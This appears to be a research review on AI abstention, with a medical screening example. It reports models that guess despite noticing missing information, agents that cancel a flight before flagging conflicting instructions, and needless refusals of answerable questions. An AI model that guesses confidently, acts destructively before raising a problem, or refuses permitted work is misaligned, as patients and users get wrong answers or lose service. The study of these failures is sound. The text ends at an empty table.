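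The models often mentioned the problem in their reasoning but ignored it in their final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this mismatch in five open reasoning models, using mathematics problems that lacked a condition or were otherwise unsolvable. They interrupted the models at several points in their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have kept reasoning until it ran out of space, it replied "I don't know" at least once. A simple classifier could also tell from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning.

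Liu, Liu and colleagues used this signal to prompt the model to abstain. For Qwen3-14B, the largest of the five models, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The model therefore often contained the information needed to abstain, but training had given that information little influence on the final answer.

### Why guessing pays

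Reasoning models learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. Its expected rewards are

guess: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

"I don't know": 0

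When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or declining earns 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so declining is better. If a wrong answer loses only 0.1 points, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.12, so guessing is still better. The break-even penalty for this guess is 0.25. In general, with a penalty of λ, guessing is better if the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ).

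Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a faulty reward explains why longer reasoning hurts abstention. Their tests of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training, support this. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct results.

The same incentive exists in tests that report only accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, scores models from −100 to 100. Declining to answer carries no penalty, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

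### Training a model to fall back

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward abstention directly. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns *c*, a number between 0 and 1. With this reward, a model should attempt a question only if its chance of success is above *c*, which is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *d*.

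Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach models when to fall back. Falling back is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model soon does it almost every time and produces hardly any successes for training to reinforce. When the team trained a small network on mazes, every fallback reward they tried from 0.3 upwards made it give up on every maze. With a reward of 0.1, it stopped using the fallback.

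Their method, *GracefulRL*, keeps the same order of preference but changes the quantity that training maximizes. For each task it is

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls steeply, so training pushes hard against giving up completely. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
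2. A program labels each attempt as a success, a fallback or an error.
3. Every success gets a weight of (1 − *c*) divided by the number of successes.
4. Every success and every fallback also gets *c* divided by the number of attempts that were not errors.
5. Training makes attempts with above-average weight more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose *c* = 0.5 and ten attempts include one success, three fallbacks and six errors. The success has a weight of 0.625, each fallback 0.125 and each error 0, so the average is 0.1. The success is 0.525 above average and each fallback is 0.025 above it, a ratio of 21 to 1. With the plain rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the ratio would be 3 to 1. (The actual method adds a small constant to the divisors to steady the weights.) If none of the ten attempts succeeds, the step cannot reinforce success, so the model must be able to solve some tasks from the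 start.

The team trained two small versions of Qwen3 on mathematics problems, using five values of *c* and adding a matching instruction to each problem. For *c* = 0.8, the instruction included "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate was 79.1% with the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% with the most careful one. The share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

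Those figures also show that the careful version solved fewer problems. An error rate of 79.1% means that the optimistic version solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the careful version solved at most 17.8% and declined at least 73%. It lost about one in seven of the problems it could have solved. At least a third of its answers were wrong, although a model that followed the plain reward perfectly at *c* = 0.8 would be wrong less than 20% of the time. The new objective may be part of the reason, because it does not rule out guessing on hard problems. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, the new objective is highest when the model attempts the problem a quarter of the time, whereas the plain reward is highest when the model always declines.

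Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention, which penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.472 with the instruction for *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 with the one for *c* = 0.8. A standard Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. In Minesweeper, a moderate fallback reward raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

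### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, address the gap between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it finally answers. On unanswerable questions, the models they tested typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. The team's method rewards them for stopping:

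1. The model produces several chains of reasoning and answers for each question. About 60% of the training questions are unanswerable.
2. A second language model checks whether each result is right. For an unanswerable question, the right result is to abstain.
3. The second model also finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence *k* of *n*, the wasted share of the reasoning is (*n* − *k*) / *n*.
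4. The reward is 0.5, plus 0.5 for a right result, minus half the wasted share.

A model that mentions the gap in sentence 5 receives a reward of about 0.92 if it abstains after sentence 6, 0.625 if it abstains after sentence 20, and 0.125 if it continues to sentence 20 and then guesses. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the team found no sign that the models learned to do this.

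Recall on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average across four small models. The team compared the method with two simpler rewards, which also improved abstention:

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average reasoning length on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,261 tokens |
| Right result only | −2 points | 1,170 tokens |
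| Right result, minus a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 tokens |
| Right result, minus a penalty for wasted reasoning | −3 points | 591 tokens |

The simplest reward improved abstention just by treating a justified "I don't know" as correct, which supports the explanation based on guessing. The penalty for wasted reasoning mainly saved computation, and it reduced accuracy less than a penalty on all reasoning did.

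Unlike GracefulRL, this method needs training questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. It can be hard to decide when an abstention is justified. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) presents one response from its trained model as a correct abstention. A medical exam question asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, and the model chose "I don't know" because the question supposedly lacked context. But the exam lists a correct answer, so the response looks more like a needless refusal.

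### Confidence when evidence is removed

A clinic could instead leave the model unchanged and withhold its low-confidence answers. This works only if confidence falls when the model receives less evidence. When Ortiz cut the video frames that Gemini 2.0 Flash saw from about 18 to 6, the model's average stated confidence over 300 questions fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run, Ortiz calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, and this measure rose from 0.870 to 0.876.

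Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has. The comparison of 18 and 6 frames is weak support for this, because the missing frames did little harm. In the run with stated confidence, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a perfectly calibrated model would have lowered its confidence by about four points, and the tested model lowered its confidence by nearly three.

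Another of his comparisons is more convincing. He gave the model six frames from only the first or only the second half of each video, and again used the probabilities of the answer options:

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 18, from the whole video | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, from the whole video | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, from the first half | 77.3% | 86.1% |
| 6, from the second half | 78.7% | 87.2% |

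When half of the video was missing, accuracy fell by four or five points but confidence fell by at most one, so the gap between them grew from about five points to about nine. The model is old, and 300 questions are too few to measure such differences precisely. But a clinic that relied on this kind of confidence could get an overconfident reading when part of a scan was missing.

### Frontier models in 2026

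Newer models still often proceed when they should stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *AgentAbstain* as *agents*, which carry out tasks with software tools. Their automated system generated 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or ask a question on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

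| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models have almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often went ahead when it should have stopped, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often failed to complete tasks that had nothing wrong with them. Some of Claude's failures on these tasks were needless refusals, and others may have been missed steps. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool.

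For medical questions, Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. He then measured how often each model gave a confident, definitive answer as if nothing were missing. Models from the other three companies judged the responses:

| Model | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
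| Grok 4.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% |

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. When GPT-5.5 judged its own answers, its rate was 14%. In a sample of 50 responses, the four AI judges rated 66% to 84% as appropriate, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% as appropriate, so the rates in the table may be too low. However, some of the shortened messages did not call for caution. Of the 33 different messages in that sample, 14 were still answerable and seven asked for administrative help or rewriting.

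The models' ranking also depends on the test. Afrasyab removed the patient descriptions from 300 medical exam questions and added an option for insufficient information. Claude Opus 4.8, the most cautious model in conversation, still chose a medical answer 22% of the time, more often than the other three. Grok 4.3 did so least often, at 9%. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a model that abstains well in one format will do so in another.

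Neither medical test shows how often the models needlessly decline complete questions, because every question in them was incomplete. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) addresses this by scoring answerable and unanswerable questions separately in its test of models that read images and text, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also warns that a second model added to check the answers can overrule too many correct ones.

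Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists results for more recent models on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 10%. It would then have given a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not get right.

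### Which findings from 2025 still hold

Kirichenko and colleagues found that accuracy and abstention can change independently, and the agent tests support this. Models that completed a task were slightly less likely to abstain correctly on its counterpart. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention improves little with model size, but it can still improve in new generations. Between generations, correct abstention rose by 13 percentage points for Claude and 22 for Gemini, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks and worse at abstaining.

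The harm from reasoning training also appears in Tsvilodub and colleagues' 2026 comparison of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. But the harm comes from how developers train these models, since rewarding justified abstention reversed much of it. This evidence comes from small models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters among those trained with either of the new methods, so it does not show how much of the ability to abstain the leading companies' current reasoning models have lost or regained.

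### Keeping to a declared use

A question can be complete and easy for a model but still fall outside the model's declared use. A 2026 FDA discussion paper covers generative devices, whose makers can state such limits in a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested in *OffTopicEval* whether open models keep to these limits. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, each specifying a role, permitted topics and forbidden topics. They asked the assistants questions within their roles, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look relevant. For instance, an assistant that schedules medical appointments might get a mathematics problem disguised as a question about appointments.

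These are the results in English for four of the models:

| Model | Accepted questions within its role | Refused unrelated questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral refused far more of the disguised questions than the other models, but it also refused 27% of the questions it should have answered. Lei and colleagues had a language model disguise the questions, so ordinary users would probably cause fewer failures. Still, a patient who mentions an appointment and then asks about a drug dose could produce a similar mixture by accident. Extra prompting that directed Llama-3.3 back to its system prompt raised its combined score by 41%.

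The check on declared criteria would stop the 15-year-old's photograph because a program can read the date of birth from a separate field. In a conversation, the patient's age may come up only in passing or not at all. A maker could ask for the age in a form before the conversation starts and have a program apply the limit, without relying on the language model.

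## What happens to the cases a model declines

When a program turns away the 15-year-old's photograph, somebody still has to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the usual case for abstention: if a medical model can answer "I don't know", staff can seek more expertise or collect more data. Three premises have to hold before this makes patients safer:

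1. The person who receives the case decides as well as if there had been no model.
2. That person is competent to decide the case and available to do so.
3. The burden of refusal falls fairly on different groups of patients.

Most of the studies described so far leave all three untested, because the researchers stopped counting once the model abstained.

### Deciding after a model has abstained

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how 259 clinicians from nine US states decide after a model abstains. The study used written cases of 45 real patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so every patient required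 three diagnoses and three treatment decisions.

Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI. For the next six, a model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100, and three of these patients had at least one score that the team marked for hiding. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked scores. Clinicians in the second group could not continue until they had confirmed that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

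The results below cover only the marked conditions:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the wrong scores brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the clinicians made different mistakes. They missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they had without AI, though only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Fewer false diagnoses offset the extra missed ones, so accuracy alone would have shown little change. For respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues consider a missed treatment potentially more harmful than an unnecessary one.

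The paper suggests three explanations. Some clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than those whose scores were hidden. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and pushed clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly more difficult, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

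The cases without AI always came first, so the order could explain part of the change. The order does not affect the comparison between the two randomized groups, in which hiding the scores halved the false diagnoses but did not reduce the missed ones. The experiment also did not test a detector. The researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the true diagnoses, and they hid some correct scores too, about 11% of the total hidden, to imitate an imperfect system. A real detector would also leave some wrong scores visible to clinicians.

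### Whether to show the declined prediction

An earlier experiment found that people were more accurate when told that a model had abstained. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had declined all 80 photographs. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone, perhaps because people concentrated harder on photographs they thought were difficult.

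Seeing the model's prediction lowered people's accuracy, with or without the note. When the prediction appeared without the note, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model had classified correctly and fell by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people already agreeing with most of the model's correct predictions before seeing them, which left fewer answers for those predictions to change than for the wrong ones.

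With those two effects, showing the prediction would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of the cases it declined. The team had chosen photographs on which the model was right half the time. Across all the photographs it declined, it was right 57.7% of the time, so showing its prediction would have caused an average loss of about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. In the eye-screening example, the model was right on 130 of the 200 declined photographs, or 65%, so showing its answers might have made almost no difference. In the respiratory study, nearly all the hidden scores were wrong, so showing them was bound to do harm.

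These percentages would differ for other people and tasks. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will generalize, and two wildlife experts who took the same test showed a slightly different pattern. In the wildlife task, the model made a single prediction, which people either saw or did not, whereas in the respiratory task some scores stayed visible when others were hidden. This difference could explain why abstention helped in the wildlife task but increased missed treatments in the respiratory task. An eye model that reported separately on retinopathy, glaucoma and macular degeneration would be more like the respiratory model, and a doctor who saw two scores and one deferral might pay too little attention to the disease without a score.

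Abstention can also change how people treat the answers they receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), participants made personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it at random. All the advice it gave was sound. Abstention made people who considered themselves financial experts more likely to accept the remaining advice, and it tended to make others less likely to. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the first effect to relief from having to weigh the AI's opinion against their own every time. If this carries over to medicine, a confident specialist might accept more of an abstaining model's answers, while a less confident nurse at a screening clinic might accept fewer. Whether either change helps patients depends on how accurate those answers are.

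### When the human is less accurate

Suppose the eye model again reads 1,000 photographs and gets 100 wrong. The clinic passes the 200 least certain readings to a human grader, including 70 that the model got wrong. If the grader gets 40 of the 200 wrong, the clinic's total falls from 100 errors to 70. If a less experienced grader gets 80 wrong, the total rises to 110. The model's selective risk is 3.75% either way (30 errors in the other 800 photographs), because that figure excludes the grader's mistakes.

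Even with the better grader, the clinic can defer too much. The table assumes that the grader is wrong about 20% of the hardest 200 photographs, 15% of the next 200 and 10% of the rest:

| Coverage | Model's errors | Selective risk | Grader's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 30 | 3.75% | 40 | 70 |
| 60% | 14 | 2.3% | 70 | 84 |
| 0% | 0 | No answers | 130 | 130 |

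The grader reviewing the deferred photographs makes more mistakes overall than the model, but the clinic gets the best results when the model defers the hardest fifth. At 60% coverage, when the model defers 40% of the photographs, selective risk (its error rate on those it keeps) is lower still, but patients as a group get worse decisions than when it defers a fifth.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, point out that an ordinary risk-coverage curve therefore makes constant abstention look best. They replace it with a joint curve that counts everyone's mistakes:

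joint risk at coverage *c* = model's errors / all cases + humans' errors / all cases

They tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. 66 doctors had also assessed the images, giving about 14 opinions per patient. At the best coverage, every combination of model and doctors was more accurate than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined F1 score was about 4% higher than for the model or the doctors alone, and the doctors had to read only a quarter of the cases.

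The best coverage varied with the method of measuring confidence. On familiar data, one method worked best when the model answered 60% of cases and another when it answered 95%. At unfamiliar hospitals and on unfamiliar machines, the system had to defer more cases. These results are somewhat optimistic because Konuk and colleagues picked the best thresholds after seeing the outcomes. The doctors also gave their opinions without knowing that a model would decline some of the cases, so the joint curve is valid only if this knowledge would not have changed their decisions.

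### Learning to defer

A clinic can use the human's accuracy to choose which cases to defer, as well as to evaluate the result. In *learning to defer*, the system estimates how likely both the model and the human are to be right about each case. If these probabilities are *m* and *h*, and *k* is the cost of the human's time on a scale where an error costs 1, the system should

defer when *m* < *h* − *k*

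This is Chow's rule with a different abstention cost for each case. His fixed cost *d* becomes (1 − *h*) + *k*, the human's chance of error plus the cost of their time. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about each of two photographs, and *k* is 0.05. If the human grader has a 90% chance of being right about the first and a 60% chance about the second, the system defers only the first, whereas a confidence threshold would defer both or neither.

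In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained models to defer in this way and compared them with models that learned only to reject uncertain cases. The deferring models adapted to the strengths and weaknesses of the person who would receive the case. At every deferral rate, their decisions combined with that person's were more accurate than those made with the reject-only models, and the best combinations outperformed both the human and an ordinary classifier. Later work by Mozannar and Sontag, described in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), treats prediction and deferral as one problem, so that a model can concentrate on the cases the person finds hard.

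To learn this, the system needs a record of the human's decisions on similar cases. The record becomes outdated if the clinic hires new graders, and it doesn't help with kinds of patients it leaves out. If the company has collected decisions only about adults, the system has no good estimate of either *m* or *h* for the 15-year-old. The clinic must then rely on other evidence that the person can handle the case, such as an eye doctor's training and experience with teenagers.

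People and models also tend to find the same cases difficult. Without AI, clinicians in the respiratory study made the right diagnosis 66% of the time for the marked conditions and 80% of the time for the others. In the wildlife study, when participants could not see the prediction, they were right about 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had not. The person who receives a declined case may therefore need better evidence as well as more skill. For the five test cases, the clinic could do the following:

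| Case | Suitable next step |
|---|---|
| Blurred photo | Take another photo, or examine the eye if a cataract causes the blur |
| 15-year-old | Ask an eye doctor who treats teenagers to assess the photo |
| Another camera | Ask a human grader to read the photo, or repeat it with the usual camera |
| Rare eye disease | Ask a specialist to examine the whole eye |
| Borderline retinopathy | Ask a specialist to examine the eye, since the photo supports either answer |

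The clinic can choose the right step only if it knows why the model abstained. If all five cases arrive with the same message, a grader might spend time on a photograph that should have been retaken. A doctor might look only for retinopathy if the patient with the rare disease is labeled an "uncertain retinopathy case."

Competent people also need enough time to assess the declined cases. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients a day and the model declines 20, but the specialist can assess only 15. The queue grows by five patients a day and reaches 1,250 after 250 working days. Neither selective risk nor joint risk includes the harm caused by waiting. In the wildlife project, the model declined only about 1% of photographs, so the estimated human work fell from 302 hours a month to three.

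### Who gets refused

A confidence threshold that works well on average can do little for some groups, or even harm them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They divided each dataset into groups by whether a misleading clue pointed to the right answer. In the X-ray data, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube or other support device, some of whom are still undiagnosed and untreated.

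As the models declined more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not rise as much. That group's accuracy fell in a task about hair colour, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell in three others, including the X-ray task. In the fifth, a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model went from answering every case to answering half of them, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

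Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if its answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If *F*(*t*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of *t* or less, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

accuracy = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (1 − *F*(τ) + *F*(−τ))

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages. A threshold of 1, which on their scale corresponds to a stated probability of 0.88, has these effects:

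| Average margin | Accuracy when answering everyone | Accuracy with the threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

In the first group, most wrong answers have low confidence, so the threshold removes them. In the third group, wrong answers are more common and often have higher confidence than right ones, so the threshold removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal, raising the threshold improves accuracy when accuracy starts at 50% or more and reduces it when accuracy starts lower. The second group's accuracy improves, but its gap with the first group widens from 24.2 to 27.4 percentage points. The model is also more likely to decline patients in the second group.

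The team then compared each model with a hypothetical model that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose at random which to keep. For the worst-served group, the real models did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones. The results show that a maker has to check accuracy and coverage within each group, but they don't measure how often abstention harms a particular population, because most of the groups were defined by a misleading clue instead of by age or ethnicity.

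### Making refusal fairer

One remedy is to reduce the differences between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues used *group distributionally robust optimization*, which trains a model to minimize the average loss of the group where that loss is highest, instead of the average over everyone. Accuracy then became similar across groups, and declining more cases consistently improved accuracy for the worst-served group, though small disadvantages remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels for the training cases, and it cannot help a group with no training cases, such as teenagers in the eye-screening example.

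Other remedies change what a system must achieve when it abstains. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) requires models that predict a quantity to perform better for every subgroup as they abstain more often. It proves that a model meets this requirement if group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the model's internal features contain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that rejects both uncertain predictions and those it identifies as unfair. On data about reoffending, this reduced differences in error rates between demographic groups.

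A model with little data about a small group will also often be uncertain about its members. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using information from the larger groups that contain the small one, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out any fair yes-or-no prediction. That could reduce needless refusals, but it could also produce a wrong answer if the small group differs from the larger one, as teenagers with diabetes may differ from adults.

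Equal refusal rates across groups are not always the right target. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a model that predicts how pupils will answer mathematics questions. When it abstained on 20% of cases overall, it abstained on 19–22% for every gender category, but on 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. Older pupils get harder questions, which probably explains the difference. Forcing the rates to match across school years would make the model give more predictions that are likely to be wrong, or decline more of the easy cases.

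A model that abstains more often for some groups can disadvantage them if declined cases go through a slower or less consistent process. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of loan applicants from groups with little credit history. A model is more often uncertain about these applicants, so they wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. The paper argues that a neutral uncertainty threshold could amount to indirect discrimination under UK equality law unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It considers flagging uncertain predictions legally preferable to abstaining because flagging keeps everyone in the same process and lets the human see the prediction.

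A flag may not lead to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite research on lenders in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged people. In the wildlife experiment, showing an uncertain prediction could also reduce accuracy. A clinic that chooses flags for fairness would still need to test whether they improve its staff's decisions.

### Does refusal deny patients a benefit?

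Even a fair refusal process withholds the tool from some patients, and these may be people whom health services already serve badly. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the human right to health might require access to medical AI, but its argument covers only tools with evidence of a health benefit over existing care. For patients outside the validated population, that evidence is usually missing.

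Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, argue that withholding a tool from an under-represented group is justified if using it would do the group more harm than good. One example is a University of Cambridge model that uses the records of almost a million women to predict outcomes for breast cancer patients. The researchers left men out because only about 1% of breast cancer patients are men and their disease differs biologically. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider this ethical because men could receive bad advice if the model included them, while withholding it from women until it worked for men would harm many women and help no one.

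Vandersluis and Savulescu's harder example is melanoma in people with dark skin, where past injustice may have contributed to the shortage of data. The algorithm behind Google's DermAssist app had only 46 training samples out of 16,530 from people with the darkest skin type, and one validation sample out of 4,146. By the formula behind the rule of three, a correct answer on that one sample would have been compatible with an error rate as high as 95%. Google later gathered more data, but too little information is public to tell whether the app helped or harmed these patients. They might still have benefited if it mainly produced false alarms that led more of them to see a specialist. In that case, Vandersluis and Savulescu would offer the app to everyone and state its accuracy for each group. If it did more harm than good for people with dark skin, they would offer it only to people with light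 skin while the maker urgently collected more data.

Vandersluis and Savulescu attach conditions to any exclusion. The maker must tell excluded patients why it has left them out and when it expects to include them, and health services should give them easier access to human diagnosis. They also want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason, because otherwise companies could save money by developing products only for the majority. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, add in *Generalization* that excluded patients should see an expert clinician who can provide an equivalent standard of care. They also warn that an automatic detector may fail on the very patients it is meant to protect.

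Excluding patients leaves them no worse off if their existing care continues. But if a clinic dismisses its human graders because the model can read most photographs, a 15-year-old whom the model declines loses a service. If the clinic never had a grader, refusal could mean no assessment, and even an unvalidated model might find disease that would otherwise go undetected. It might also falsely reassure the patient, and we can't know which is more likely without testing the model on teenagers. Until that is done, a safer rule is to refer every teenager for a human assessment, whatever the model's output.

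## What the law requires makers to declare

A clinic can send every teenager to a human grader only if it knows that the company tested its model on adults alone. Medical device law in the United States and the European Union requires makers to state which patients a product is for. It does not generally require the product to detect other kinds of patients, although the rules for cars that drive themselves on motorways include a similar requirement.

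| Rule | What the maker declares | Who receives it | Force | Must the system detect outside cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Patients, conditions and warnings | FDA and users | Binding | No general duty |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Equipment, data, subgroup results and limitations | FDA and users | Recommendation, in draft | No |
| US rule on health records software (HTI-1) | Intended patients and those to avoid | Users of certified software | Binding for certified software, with repeal proposed | No |
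| EU Medical Device Regulation | Target groups and contraindications | Users and certifying bodies | Binding | Only if the maker's risk analysis calls for it |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, foreseeable risks and results for groups | Organizations that use the system | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Not expressly |
| UN Regulation 157 | Situations in which the car hands back control | Approval authorities and drivers | Binding in countries that apply it | Yes |

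### The label of an American device

US law starts from a device's *intended use*, which federal regulations define as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Advertisements, sales pitches and the device's design can be evidence of that intent, so a company whose label covers only adults could still break the law if its sales staff offered the model to children's hospitals. The more specific *indications for use* name the conditions the device diagnoses or treats and describe the patients it is for.

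FDA reviews the indications before it lets a device of this kind onto the market. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it had authorized more than a thousand AI devices by 2025, most of them through a process called 510(k). In this process, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker's summary has to describe the patient population "where appropriate". A major change in intended use requires a new submission, so the eye-screening company would probably have to apply again if it wanted to add teenagers.

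The label must also give *adequate directions for use*. For a product sold to the public, this means directions that let a layperson use it safely and for its intended purpose. Prescription devices are exempt from this, but their labelling must give licensed practitioners the indications, hazards, contraindications (reasons not to use the device) and precautions. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires warnings against use by children or in particular medical conditions if such use may endanger health. A device without the required labelling is "misbranded", and selling it is illegal.

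These duties work better for known dangers than for uses where the device's accuracy is unknown. The eye-screening company has to state that its device is for adults with diabetes. It also has to warn against use on a 15-year-old if that use may be dangerous, but it has no data on the danger. The general rules do not require the software to check a patient's date of birth, although FDA can attach conditions to particular types of device.

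### What FDA recommends for AI labels

The general labelling rules do not mention training data. In January 2025, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* suggested that a clear account of the model and its performance could be one way to satisfy the rule on adequate directions. The document is draft *guidance*, FDA's term for non-binding advice on complying with the law. The table applies the draft's main recommendations about the validated population to the eye-screening model.

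| Recommended label content | What the eye-screening company might write |
|---|---|
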